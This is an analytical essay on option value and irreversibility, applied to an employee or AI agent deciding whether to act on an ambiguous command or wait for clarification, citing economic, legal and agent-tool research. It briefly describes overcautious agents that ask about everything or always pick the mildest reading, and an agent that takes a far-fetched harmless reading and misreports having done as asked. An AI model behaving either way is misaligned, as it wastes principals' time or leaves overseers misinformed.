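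The table gives his choices in thousands of pounds. It leaves out the change to the quarterly plan, which he can make today in any case and reverse at almost no cost.

| What he does | She meant the lease (90%) | She did not (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the lease today | 40 | −200 | 16 |
| Waits for her answer and follows it | 39 | 0 | 35.1 |
| Ends the lease tomorrow without an answer | 39 | −200 | 15.1 |
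| Never ends the lease | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ending the lease today has an expected value of 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 200 = 16. Waiting for her answer has an expected value of 0.9 × 39 = 35.1, because he will leave the lease alone if she says she meant the plan. He should wait, even though he is fairly sure she wants the lease ended and ending it now would do some good on average.

The employee does not need to know the exact loss to decide. Waiting costs an expected £900 (90% of £1,000) and saves an expected tenth of what the company would lose by a mistaken notice, so waiting is better if that loss is more than £9,000. He may not know whether replacing the warehouse would cost £150,000 or £300,000, but he can probably tell that it would cost more than £9,000.

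### Three option values

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates three values that economists often run together. All three can be read off the table.

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with an answer minus the value of waiting without one, or 35.1 − 15.1 = 20. It measures what the employee gains from learning the answer, assuming he waits either way. In this example it equals the expected loss that the answer lets him avoid, a tenth of £200,000.

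The **simple option value** is the value of waiting without an answer minus the value of never ending the lease, or 15.1 − 0 = 15.1. It measures what he gains from still being able to act tomorrow, even if he learns nothing overnight. Because he has a 90% chance of being right, ending the lease a day late is much better than never ending it.

The **Dixit-Pindyck option value** is the best he can do if he may wait for an answer minus the best he can do if he must choose now or never. Here it is 35.1 − 16 = 19.1. This is option value in the ordinary sense, the value to him of being able to decide later. The $86 in the widget example is the same measure.

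The quasi-option value is 20 and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 19.1. The difference of 0.9 is the expected cost of delay. The quasi-option value leaves this cost out because the employee waits in both of the cases it compares. The Dixit-Pindyck value subtracts it because someone who had to decide today would end the lease today and save the day's cost.

The value of waiting to build the widget factory divides in the same way. By Traeger's definitions, the quasi-option value is about $114 and the simple option value about $273. Delay costs the firm about $27, because the year's lost revenue exceeds the saving from paying for the factory a year later. Subtracting $27 from $114 gives Pindyck's $86, allowing for rounding.

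*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that investors should go ahead with a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information still to come. In the Leeds case, the cost is 0.9 and the information is worth 20, so by this rule it is better to wait.

Economists have sometimes treated these values as the same. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the environmental and financial versions were equivalent. His proof cancels first-period benefits from both sides, which is valid only if the decision maker would postpone even without expecting to learn anything. The employee in Leeds would not, because ending the lease today is worth 16 and ending it tomorrow without an answer is worth 15.1. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate with showing in 2005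 that the two values differ.

The OECD chapter's preferred definition of quasi-option value is the value of waiting minus the value of acting now or never acting, whichever is higher. This gives 19.1 in the Leeds case. The chapter notes that some other analyses use the term for the whole difference between waiting for an answer and never acting, which would be 35.1. Anyone reading a figure for quasi-option value therefore needs to know which definition was used.

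The values also respond differently when the facts change. The next table varies the Leeds example, again in thousands of pounds.

| Case | End the lease today | Wait until tomorrow | Quasi-option value | Simple option value | Dixit-Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 35.1 | 20 | 15.1 | 19.1 |
| Only a 50% chance that she meant the lease | −80 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 0 | 19.5 |
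| Ending the lease tomorrow gains only 10 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No answer comes tomorrow | 16 | 15.1 | 0 | 15.1 | 0 |

If the chance is 50%, the employee would not end the lease on either day without an answer. All of the option's value then comes from the answer, and the two measures agree. He also avoids an expected loss of 80 by not acting today, but he would avoid it in a now-or-never choice too, so the Dixit-Pindyck value does not include it.

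If the gain falls to 10 by tomorrow, the employee should end the lease today. The quasi-option value is still 9, because an answer would help him if he did wait, so a positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. As Traeger shows, he must add the simple option value and compare the total with the expected value of acting now. Here the total is 9, which is less than the 16 he can expect from acting now, whereas in the original example it was 35.1.

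The Dixit-Pindyck value gives a simpler rule. If it is positive, he should wait. If it is zero, he should act now when doing so has a positive expected value and otherwise leave the lease alone. Traeger recommends this value for making the decision and the other two for explaining how much of the benefit comes from learning.

### Expected value and the risk of counting twice

In *Metis AI*, an essay on why some computer-based work resists automation, Li (2026) writes that most AI system design is based on maximising expected value. Li claims that this approach systematically gives too little weight to quasi-option value because it treats a decision as a one-shot calculation, and that the result is a bias towards irreversible action.

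The claim is true of one-shot calculations. An employee who considers only today compares 16 with 0 and ends the lease. People make this mistake too. Fisher concedes that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, but says this has not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

An employee who maximises expected value over both days needs no extra term for flexibility. He compares an expected value of 16 for acting now with 35.1 for waiting, so he waits. The 35.1 already takes into account that he will leave the lease alone if she tells him to.

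Li also cites Dixit and Pindyck for the view that irreversible decisions call for a higher threshold, based on what the decision maker gives up instead of on the expected outcome. But in Pindyck's derivation, what the firm gives up by investing is itself an expected value, since he derives the threshold by finding the investment date with the highest expected payoff, after allowing for interest.

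An AI agent would have the bias Li describes if its calculation left out the option of waiting for the answer, or any results that arrived after its task ended. Li argues from economic theory and does not measure how often AI systems leave out either one.

An agent that tries to correct for the bias can make the opposite mistake. The OECD chapter quotes a textbook by Freeman and colleagues, who describe quasi-option value as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures" and warn that nobody can estimate it separately and add it to a list of costs and benefits. Someone who has already worked out the best sequence of decisions doesn't need to calculate it.

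Adding the quasi-option value to the value of waiting can lead to the wrong choice, because it counts the benefit of the manager's answer twice. When ending the lease tomorrow gains only 10, acting today is worth 16 and waiting is worth 9, so the employee should act. If he adds the quasi-option value of 9 because waiting preserves flexibility, waiting appears to be worth 18, and he waits.

The same caution applies to the factory. Pindyck shows that the firm can treat the $386 it would get by waiting as a cost of building now, which brings the full cost to $1,186. The factory is worth only $1,100, so the firm waits. This is the earlier comparison in a different form, so a firm that added the $386 to the cost of building now and then also compared the result with the $386 from waiting would count it twice.

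Li makes a stronger objection, calling optimisation the wrong approach altogether where a mistake could do unlimited harm. If the harm were unlimited, however, even a tiny chance of it would outweigh any gain, and maximising expected value would rule the action out. An agent that maximised expected value would then be too cautious, since most actions carry some chance of disaster. A more practical difficulty is that someone may have to act without a reliable estimate of the harm. The calculation is then only as good as the guess, although a rough guess may be enough, as in Leeds.

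### Waiting without learning

If the manager will not answer (the last row of the second table), the quasi-option value is zero, because the employee will know no more tomorrow than he does today. The simple option value is still 15.1, but he can get 16 by acting now. On these figures he should end the lease today, because waiting would cost the company an expected £900. Fisher likewise argues that the option to postpone an investment has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

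The quasi-option value is proportional to the chance of getting an answer, so if there is an even chance that the manager replies tomorrow, it is 10. Waiting is then worth 25.1, still well above 16, because a mistake would do far more harm than a day's delay.

### Choices of degree

The land model allows only two choices in each period. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices, or for benefits that rise linearly with the amount of development. In those cases, the prospect of learning more never makes the irreversible step more attractive. Ending a lease is an all-or-nothing choice, so the result covers it.

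"Scale back the Leeds warehouse" is different, because the employee can give up any share of the space. Epstein (1980) showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* that, for choices like this, better information later does not always favour a more flexible first step.

His condition concerns how the value of a slightly larger first step depends on what the decision maker later believes. Let x be the size of the first step, π her beliefs after the news arrives, and J(x, π) the best result she can then expect. The slope of J with respect to x is the extra value she gets from making x slightly larger. Epstein's theorem has two halves:

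- If the slope is concave in π, the prospect of better information leads to a first step that is smaller or the same.
- If the slope is convex in π, it leads to a first step that is larger or the same.

Better information moves her later beliefs closer to certainty one way or the other. When a curve is concave, spreading out the inputs lowers the average result, so a larger first step becomes less valuable; when it is convex, the opposite happens. The condition doesn't depend on which step is easier to reverse, so in some problems better information favours the less flexible one.

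Epstein's example is a person who divides her money between spending and saving over three periods. Saving more in the first period keeps more choices open, since she cannot save money she has already spent. The return on her second-period savings is uncertain, but she learns something about it before deciding how much to save in that period. Saving more at first would prepare her for good news, but whether she does so depends on how willing she is to let her spending vary from one period to another.

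Suppose she starts with £100, and her first-period savings keep their value. Her second-period savings will either shrink to a quarter or grow fourfold, with equal chances. Her satisfaction from spending an amount c is −1/c, so she strongly prefers steady spending. She saves £71.10 in the first period if she will learn nothing before her second decision, but only £70.30 if she will know the return by then. Knowing the return lets her divide the remaining money better, which improves her later periods, so she spends a little more now to keep her spending steadier.

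Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may do harm later, while scientists are still finding out how much. They concluded that expected scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence here measures how much more people save when their future becomes less certain. Gollier and his coauthors describe the required conditions as quite restrictive but plausible.

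Narain and colleagues reply that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so cutting back may still be right when the condition fails. They accept the savings example as a real exception but consider it a special case. The exception does not arise if the decision maker cares about the total benefit over time and not about how evenly it is spread. People usually assess investments this way, and the manager would probably assess a warehouse this way too.

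According to a related abstract, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the original result also holds when information is worth more to someone who has kept more flexibility. The Leeds command meets this condition because the manager's answer is worth £20,000 to an employee who has left the lease alone and nothing to one who has already ended it. With a command to scale back, the employee should check whether the manager's answer would still be more useful after a small cut than after a large one. It usually would be, but this is not mathematically guaranteed.

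### Why the investment threshold does not suit commands

The best-known result in this field is a threshold for investments whose value never stops changing. McDonald and Siegel assume that the value V of a project follows geometric Brownian motion, a random process in which V changes by unpredictable percentages from moment to moment. The firm can pay a fixed cost I to get the project at any time. In Pindyck's notation, it should invest once V reaches:

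V* = I × β / (β − 1)

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

Here r is the risk-free interest rate, δ is the rate at which the firm loses income by waiting, and σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates. If r and δ are both 4% a year and σ is 20%, then β is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ is 30%, the project must be worth about 2.8 times its cost. More uncertainty therefore means less investment now, even though the right to invest becomes more valuable.

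The formula assumes a kind of uncertainty that the employee does not face, so he cannot use this as a rule of thumb and carry out an irreversible reading only when the expected gain is at least twice the expected loss. The firm learns gradually as it watches the project's value change, but the future value, as Pindyck says, "is always uncertain". The manager's meaning, by contrast, was settled when she wrote her message, and most of the employee's doubt will disappear at once when she explains it. He also has no record of past fluctuations from which to estimate σ.

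Using the rule anyway could mislead him in either direction. Suppose he is 95% sure that she meant the lease and expects her answer tomorrow. Ending the lease today has an expected gain of 38 and an expected loss of 10. Under the rule he should act, because the gain is nearly four times the loss, but acting is worth 28 and waiting for her answer is worth about 37.

Now suppose he is 90% sure and she will never answer. The expected gain of 36 is less than twice the expected loss of 20, so the rule favours waiting. An investor could wait in the hope that the value would rise, but the employee has nothing to wait for, and each day of delay costs the company money.

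The widget factory is a better model for a command, because the price of widgets changes once and then stays fixed. The manager may change her mind by tomorrow, or the rent may go up, so part of the employee's uncertainty can resemble an investor's. For the ambiguity itself, he needs to estimate how likely she is to answer, how soon, and how much harm a mistake would do in the meantime.

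## Turning that value into a rule for ranking readings

The employee in Leeds did better to wait for his manager's answer even when he was 90% sure that she meant the lease. If he were certain, waiting would only waste a day. The figures from the option-value calculation are enough to find the level of confidence, between 90% and certainty, at which he should give notice without waiting.

### How sure the agent must be

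Let p be the probability that the manager meant the lease. Let B be the gain from rightly ending it today, L the loss from wrongly ending it, and d the cost of a day's delay. In the Leeds example, B is £40,000, L is £200,000 and d is £1,000.

Suppose the employee must choose now or never. Ending the lease has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, and leaving it alone has a value of zero. He should end it only if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which gives the now-or-never threshold:

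p > L / (L + B)

For Leeds this is 200/240, or 83.3%.

If the manager will explain herself tomorrow, he has a better alternative. By waiting, he has a probability p of ending the lease a day late and gaining B − d. Otherwise he leaves the lease alone and loses nothing. He should end it today only if:

pB − (1 − p)L > p(B − d)

The term pB is on both sides and cancels, leaving pd > (1 − p)L. This gives the waiting threshold:

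p > L / (L + d)

For Leeds it is 200/201, or 99.5%. Few people can tell whether they are 99% or 99.5% sure, so odds may be easier to use. In a now-or-never choice, the employee should act if he would be right more than five times for every mistake. If he expects an answer tomorrow, he would have to be right more than 200 times for every mistake, and hardly anyone reads a four-word message that reliably.

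The waiting threshold also reproduces the 88% that Pindyck calculated for the widget factory. Waiting a year costs the firm about $27 if the price rises, and having already built loses it $200 if the price falls, so the threshold is 200/227, or 88%. If the firm had to build now or never, it would gain $800 from a price rise, so a chance of a rise just over 20% would be enough to justify building.

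The two thresholds are the same when d equals B, which means a day's delay would destroy the whole gain. Pindyck makes this point about investments, saying that irreversibility affects the decision less when a firm has less time to delay and when delay costs more. The next table shows the waiting threshold for an expensive mistake and a cheap one, both with B at £40,000.

| Cost of a day's delay | Threshold if a mistake costs £200,000 | Threshold if a mistake costs £2,000 |
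|---|---|---|
| £100 | 99.95% | 95.2% |
| £1,000 | 99.5% | 66.7% |
| £10,000 | 95.2% | 16.7% |
| £40,000 (the whole gain) | 83.3% | 4.8% |

No single level of confidence suits every command. An agent that acts only when it is at least 95% sure would end the lease too readily, and would hesitate needlessly over a £2,000 mistake when each day's delay costs £1,000.

If the manager might not reply, the employee should multiply L by the chance that she will. With a 50% chance of a reply, the threshold falls only to 100/101, or 99.0%, assuming he would end the lease tomorrow if he heard nothing.

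### The bad news principle

The gain B does not appear in the waiting threshold, because the employee collects it whether he acts today or tomorrow, less the cost of delay if he waits. Suppose ending the lease would gain the company £400,000 instead of £40,000. At 90% confidence, acting today would be worth £340,000 and waiting £359,100. Waiting is better by £19,100, the same margin as with the £40,000 gain.

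This is an example of the **bad news principle**, under which only the possible bad outcomes bear on whether to wait. The economist Maoz credits it to Bernanke's 1983 article on investment cycles. According to the 1980 working paper, an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. In the Leeds case, this condition is pd > (1 − p)L, because a day's delay costs something only if the manager meant the lease.

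Bernanke proves a more general result about an investor who is indifferent between committing and waiting. If bad news becomes more likely or more severe, the investor should wait, even if the good outcomes also improve enough to make the project better on average.

A small project can therefore be worth starting at once while a much more valuable one should wait. Suppose the employee is also 90% sure that his manager wants him to accept a supplier's offer. Accepting gains £2,000 today or £1,000 tomorrow, and a mistake costs £5,000. His 90% confidence is above the threshold of 5/6, or 83.3%, so he should accept today, even though he should leave a £400,000 decision about the lease until tomorrow.

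The principle applies only while the agent will have another chance to decide. On the last day, the now-or-never threshold applies and the size of the gain matters again. The principle also assumes that the cost of delay stays the same as the gain grows. A company that gains more by ending an expensive lease usually loses more rent by ending it late, so a larger B often comes with a larger d. An employee who thinks "she will be so pleased if I have already done this" should therefore ask how much less pleased she would be tomorrow.

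### Tie-breaker, screen or weight

With more than two readings, the agent needs a way to rank them. A preference for the reversible reading can take three forms:

- As a **tie-breaker**, it applies only when the leading readings are equally likely. Otherwise the agent takes the likeliest one.
- As a **screen**, it removes any irreversible reading whose probability is below the waiting threshold. The agent then takes the likeliest reading that remains.
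- As a **weight**, it counts the harm of a mistake against the probability of each reading, so the agent may choose an unlikely reading because it is cheap to correct.

Suppose "Drop the Leeds warehouse" could also mean "stop today's deliveries to Leeds". The manager can restart deliveries tomorrow, but the company would have to pay £5,000 to customers whose orders arrived late. The employee still thinks she most likely meant the lease, but he is much less sure. The last column gives the expected gain from acting on each reading today instead of waiting for her answer.

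| Reading | Probability (p) | Loss if wrong (L) | Cost of a day's delay (d) | pd − (1 − p)L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the lease | 50% | £200,000 | £1,000 | −£99,500 |
| Stop deliveries | 30% | £5,000 | £2,000 | −£2,900 |
| Change the plan | 20% | £20 | £200 | £24 |

Each form of the rule puts a different reading first:

| Form | First choice | Second choice | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker | End the lease | Stop deliveries | Change the plan |
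| Screen | Stop deliveries | Change the plan | End the lease (removed) |
| Weight | Change the plan | Stop deliveries | End the lease |

The tie-breaker has no effect here because the readings are not equally likely. Its advantage is that it never overrides the more likely reading. Judges who apply the rule of lenity only to the most hopeless ambiguities use lenity in much the same way. But the tie-breaker lets a tiny difference in probability decide the outcome. If the lease and the plan were the only readings and equally likely, the employee would change the plan. If the lease were 51% likely and the plan 49%, he would end the lease, with nearly an even chance of losing £200,000.

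The screen removes the lease, because 50% is far below 99.5%. It then treats the other two readings as equally safe, although stopping deliveries by mistake costs 250 times as much as changing the plan by mistake. It also relies on someone correctly judging which readings are irreversible, and raters often disagree.

The weight takes account of the sizes, and using it is equivalent to applying the waiting threshold to every reading, reversible or not, and then choosing the one with the largest expected gain. The thresholds are 99.5% for the lease, 71% for the deliveries and 9% for the plan, so only the plan passes. If none had passed, the employee should have done nothing until tomorrow. If stopping deliveries needlessly cost only £500, acting on that reading would gain an expected £250, and the weight and the screen would give the same result for it.

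A weight requires more estimates than a screen, but they can be rough. At these probabilities, ending the lease today would make sense only if the employee were overestimating the harm of a mistaken notice at least 200-fold. An agent that can estimate even roughly how bad each mistake would be should use the weight. Otherwise, the screen is better than the tie-breaker, because it at least stops the agent from ending a lease on a 51% guess.

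The least likely reading can be the best choice, even when no option is irreversible. Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, gives a legal example. A statute has a right-wing reading with a 40% chance of matching what the legislature would enact, a left-wing reading with a 35% chance, and a moderate reading with a 25% chance. Elhauge concludes that a court will cause the least expected dissatisfaction by choosing the moderate reading. Suppose, for illustration, that the moderate reading is one step from each of the others, which are two steps apart. The expected error is then 0.95 steps for the right-wing reading, 1.05 for the left-wing one and 0.75 for the moderate one. The moderate reading has the lowest expected error, even though it is the most likely to be wrong, because it is never off by more than one step.

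### Does the rule replace meaning with safety?

An employee who uses the weight in this example changes the plan even though he thinks there is an 80% chance that the manager meant something else. The manager could fairly complain that he did something she hadn't asked for because it was safe.

Elhauge answers a similar complaint about judges by arguing that they can still act as the legislature's agents when a statute's meaning is unclear. Many legal scholars hold that judges must then fall back on personal judgement. Elhauge points to contracts, where courts make payment due on delivery if the contract does not say when it is due. The courts claim only that most parties would want this, not that these parties meant it. An agent can likewise serve a principal by following the rule the principal would choose for unclear messages.

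The manager would probably choose this rule, since a day's delay is much less serious for her than the risk of a mistaken notice. She can also replace it, just as legislatures can pass codes that tell courts how to read their statutes. If she tells the employee to end leases whenever he is in doubt, he no longer has a reason to wait.

This defence covers only readings that she could plausibly have meant. Elhauge's judge turns to default rules after the usual methods of interpretation have narrowed the possibilities to a few. The employee likewise needs to rule out far-fetched readings before he compares possible losses, because the formula does not exclude them. When a mistake causes no loss, L is zero and so is the threshold, so a reading can pass at any probability above zero.

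Suppose he counts "drop the Leeds warehouse file into the shared folder" as a possible reading, with one chance in a thousand of being right. Copying a file costs nothing to undo. Suppose also that Leeds is not on the quarterly plan, so the only serious readings are the lease and the deliveries, and acting on either is worth less than waiting. He ought to wait. But if a day's delay in copying the file would cost £200, copying it now has an expected gain of 20p, slightly better than waiting, so he copies the file and reports that he has done as she asked.

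The manager now believes that he has ended the lease or stopped the deliveries, so she has no reason to write again. The answer he was counting on never comes, and the cost of delay grows every day. It would have been better to do nothing and tell her so.

An agent that admitted every possible reading would also mishandle clear commands. Somebody determined to find a harmless reading could take "Give the landlord notice today" to mean "write the notice and put today's date on it." Nearly every command has a harmless reading of this kind, so the agent would almost never carry out an irreversible instruction, however plainly the principal gave it.

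A practical test is whether the manager would accept the employee's reading as an honest mistake. She might be annoyed that he thought she meant the plan, but she would see how it happened, whereas she would not believe he thought she meant the folder.

Even with that limit, the rule burdens a principal who meant the irreversible reading, because she loses a day and has to explain herself twice. The employee should count her time and irritation as part of d, along with the rent.

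### Mistakes that somebody will correct

Being able to undo a mistake helps only if somebody notices it. If the employee wrongly takes Leeds off the plan and the manager does not open the document for three months, the error lasts three months. Elhauge's theory of statutes and a recent tool for coding agents both take this into account.

Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, considers a court that has only a weak idea of which reading the legislature would prefer. He argues that the court should sometimes choose the reading more likely to make the legislature respond, even if it is less likely to be right, because the legislature's response then replaces the court's guess.

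Suppose a court gives reading X a 55% chance of matching what the legislature wants and reading Y a 45% chance. If the court chooses wrongly, the legislature has a 10% chance of amending the statute after X and an 80% chance after Y. Choosing X then leaves a lasting error 40.5% of the time (45% × 90%), and choosing Y does so only 11% of the time (55% × 20%), so the court should choose Y. If the chance of an amendment were 50% either way, the figures would be 22.5% for X and 27.5% for Y, and the court should choose X.

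Elhauge therefore requires a significant difference in how likely the legislature is to correct each reading. This requirement often favours groups with little political influence, because a ruling in their favour is more likely to make the legislature respond. In *Hamdan*, the U.S. Supreme Court read several statutes in favour of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. Congress responded with a statute that clarified its position on their trial rights, as Elhauge thinks anyone could have predicted. Elhauge explains the rule of lenity in the same way.

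Elhauge says courts should use this method only after looking for better evidence, first of what the current legislature wants and then of what the enacting one wanted. He also rejects blanket rules, such as always reading an unclear statute to have less effect, because they apply even when nobody is likely to respond. An agent that always chose the mildest reading would have the same fault. The plan is a good choice in Leeds because it is mild and because the manager will be back tomorrow and will find out what was done.

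Elhauge claims that this pattern fits the decisions of American courts, though he accepts that judges do not describe their work this way. His claim is about the results courts reach, and the judges' own explanations provide little support for it. The approach suits the manager better than a legislature, because she is the same person a day later and can usually say what she meant. When Congress overrides a ruling, it shows what its present members want, and they may disagree with those who passed the original statute.

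Software developers face a related choice when they write instructions for coding agents. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that turns these instructions into automatic checks. One of its examples is "Use pnpm", which refers to a program for installing code libraries. The developer may want to exclude only npm, the best-known alternative, or every other installer, and may have had just one part of the project in mind. The tool takes the strict reading and blocks npm and two other installers, yarn and bun, throughout the project.

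Sharma expects some of these blocks to be wrong but thinks wrongly blocking a command is better than wrongly allowing one. A developer who sees a wrong block can rewrite the instruction or add an exception. Nobody may notice a command that was wrongly allowed, and the violations accumulate in the code. Sharma adds that each wrong block shows the developer where an instruction is imprecise, which is close to Elhauge's reason for provoking a legislature.

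ContextCov does not apply the strict reading to instructions that need judgement, such as a ban on using data that belongs to another component. For these, a language model reviews the code and ContextCov issues a warning instead of a block.

Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming tasks from 12 software projects. With the tool, 88.3% of the agent's finished changes broke none of the rules it checks. The figure was 67.0% when the agent had only the instructions, and 50.3% when a second language model criticised its work. The agent also solved 57.3% of the tasks with ContextCov, compared with 53.0% with the instructions alone.

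The compliance figures come from ContextCov's own checks, so they partly measure how well the agent obeyed ContextCov's reading of the rules. The share of tasks solved is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's separate tests. It suggests that the blocks did not stop the agent from doing useful work overall, although on one project, pylint, the number solved fell from three of six to none. Human reviewers also examined 384 violations the tool had flagged in the projects' existing code and agreed with about 83% of them.

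This does not show that strict readings are better than lenient ones, because Sharma did not test a version of the tool that read ambiguous instructions leniently. The gains may come instead from giving the agent immediate, specific feedback. Sharma's argument also assumes that a developer will see the wrong block. If the agent works unattended for a week, nobody will override the block until the week is over.

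### When caution costs too much

Short delays can cost more in total than the mistakes they prevent. Suppose the employee handles 1,000 unclear messages a year and guesses right 98% of the time. A mistake costs £500 on average, and a day's delay costs £50 when his guess would have been right. Mistakes cost the company an expected £10 a message if he acts at once, while delays cost it an expected £49 a message if he always waits. Always waiting would therefore leave the company £39,000 a year worse off.

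The waiting threshold already allows for this. For these messages it is 500/550, or 91%, so at 98% he should act. But if he rounds the £50 down to zero because it looks small compared with a possible mistake, then d is zero, the threshold is L/L, or 100%, and he can never act without her confirmation. An agent that ignores small delays will therefore ask about everything, however accurate its guesses are.

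People may also overvalue the option itself. Shin and Ariely (2004) tested this with a computer game in *Keeping Doors Open*. Players saw three doors, each leading to a room, and had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100. Each click inside a room paid a small random sum, while moving to another room used up a click and paid nothing. The doors stayed open for some players, but for the others a door shrank with every click they made elsewhere and disappeared for good after 15 unless they clicked on it to restore it.

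In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click. Players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 16.70 times on average, compared with 7.47 for the others. They gave up 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, while the others gave up 8%. Shin and Ariely did not treat this as proof of a mistake, because the players did not know what the rooms paid and had to explore.

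The later experiments tested other explanations:

- **Ignorance.** Some players in the second experiment had a practice round, and others learned in advance that all the rooms paid the same on average. Both groups changed rooms less, but the threat of losing a door still had about as much effect.
- **Hidden costs.** In the third experiment, some players paid 3 cents for every move, on top of the lost click. Across both cost conditions, players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 13.26 times, compared with 5.36 for the others.
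- **Equal rooms.** In the fourth experiment, the rooms paid averages of 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents, so players had a reason to abandon the poorer ones. They changed rooms 12.76 times when doors could disappear and 6.06 times when they could not.

The fourth experiment also included players who could bring back a lost door at no charge. They had no practical reason to keep a door from disappearing, but they still changed rooms an average of 10.38 times. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike watching an option disappear, and that this dislike matters more in the game than any wish for flexibility.

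Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, repeated the game with 63 students and found a smaller effect in the same direction, 8.9 moves against 5.5. They dispute that the behaviour is irrational. They told the students that payoffs would rise with use in one casino, fall in a second and stay level in a third, though payoffs did not actually change this way. The threat of losing a room increased switching most where students expected payoffs to fall, which is where a spare room would be most useful. Neth and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Ejova, Navarro and Perfors, in which people abandoned poor options more readily when the differences between options were easier to see.

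Their results make the behaviour look more sensible, but they do not explain why Shin and Ariely's players used clicks to protect doors they could restore at no charge. Students in the new study also changed rooms more under threat, even when they expected the room they were using to improve. The authors suggest that keeping a spare option may be a reasonable habit because people in real life can rarely be sure an option will stay good.

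The habit would distort the choice between readings if the employee counted every lost possibility in L. For each one, he should count only what the manager would lose by not having it. Suppose another warehouse will hold a space for her at £200 a day. If there is a 1% chance that she will want the space, and having it would then save her £5,000, the option is worth £50 to her. That is less than one day's charge, so he should let the space go, even though she cannot get it back.

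## When to ask, when to check and when to wait

Leaving the Leeds lease alone overnight is useful only if the employee might learn what his manager meant before he decides. She might reply to his question, or he might find the answer in company records, such as the minutes of last week's property meeting. The landlord might also call to ask when the notice the manager promised him will arrive, which would settle the matter.

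### How likely a reply must be

In the earlier example, in thousands of pounds, ending the lease today is worth 16. Waiting is worth 35.1 if the manager replies, and 15.1 if she doesn't and the employee ends the lease tomorrow anyway. If r is the chance of a reply, waiting is worth:

35.1r + 15.1(1 − r) = 15.1 + 20r

This is more than 16 when r is above 0.045, so he should wait if the chance of a reply exceeds 4.5%. A chance this small is enough because a day's delay costs an expected £900 and an answer saves an expected £20,000. If he were surer that she meant the lease, an answer would save less, so he would need a 9.5% chance of a reply at 95% confidence and a 49.5% chance at 99%.

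The calculation assumes that he can still end the lease tomorrow. If the right to end it lapses tonight, an answer tomorrow is useless.

An event that could settle the matter is a reason to wait, just as a possible reply is. If there is a 3% chance that she replies by tomorrow and an independent 3% chance that the landlord's call settles the matter, the chance of learning something is 5.9%. That justifies waiting, although neither chance would be enough alone.

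Each day without a reply makes a later reply less likely. Suppose the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that she is reading her messages and, if she is, an 80% chance that she will answer on any given day. The chance of a reply by tomorrow is then 40%. If none comes, the chance of a reply the next day is 13%, and after a second day of silence it is 3%. On these figures, he should wait two days and then give notice. This depends heavily on his being 90% sure that she meant the lease. If he were less than about 84% sure, he should leave the lease alone however long she stayed silent.

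### Asking the principal or checking the records

Records are most useful when the principal is hard to reach. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the minutes record what the manager decided, and the employee can read them this afternoon. If the manager is certain to reply tomorrow, reading them gains an expected £270, because it can only save a day's delay. If she will never reply, reading them gains an expected £6,000, because he would otherwise end the lease on a guess.

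Some questions only the principal can answer, while others have an answer on file. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, describe a program that tells an AI agent which kind it faces. The program makes five guesses at what the user wants and, for each guess, estimates how likely the agent would be to take each possible next action. It then calculates two quantities:

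User-side uncertainty = H(average of the five distributions) − average of the five H values

World-side uncertainty = average of the five H values

H is entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out. If the guesses lead to different actions, the first quantity is high and the agent asks the user. If the first is low but the second is high, the agent knows what the user wants but lacks a fact, so it checks with tools that cannot change anything. If both are low, it acts. The agent asks before it checks because what it needs to look up may depend on what the user meant.

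Suppose three of the five guesses are "end the lease" and two are "change the plan", and each leads to one obvious action. With natural logarithms, the world-side uncertainty is zero and the user-side uncertainty is 0.67, which is above the 0.25 threshold for asking, so the agent asks. If all five guesses are "end the lease", but the agent cannot tell whether to write to the landlord or to his managing agent, the user-side uncertainty is zero and the world-side uncertainty is 0.69. The agent should then read the lease instead of asking the manager.

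Li and colleagues classified 19,022 uncertain steps in simulated retail and airline customer service. The agent lacked a fact about the world in 89.1% of them and something only the customer could supply in 10.9%. In 645 steps, the agent asked the customer for something it could have looked up. A company database holds most of what a customer-service agent needs, so these proportions could be quite different for a manager's four-word message.

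In tests with a small language model, the full program completed an average of 28.2% of tasks, compared with 17.4% for the agent alone. A version that could only ask completed 25.2%, and one that could only check completed 22.9%. On the airline tasks, the check-only version did slightly better than the full program (30.0% against 29.3%), but there were only 50 of those tasks.

The method does not account for how much harm a mistake would do. It uses the same threshold for a lease as for the colour of a chart, and it can miss an unlikely reading. If an agent thinks the command is 90% likely to mean the lease and draws its five guesses in proportion to their likelihood, all five will be the lease 59% of the time. The agent would then send the notice without asking, although asking would have saved an expected £20,000.

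Checking can also discourage the agent from asking a question it still needs answered. According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), retrieved text makes language models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question is ambiguous. If the employee checks the minutes and finds only "Leeds to be dropped", they are no better informed.

### What makes a question useful

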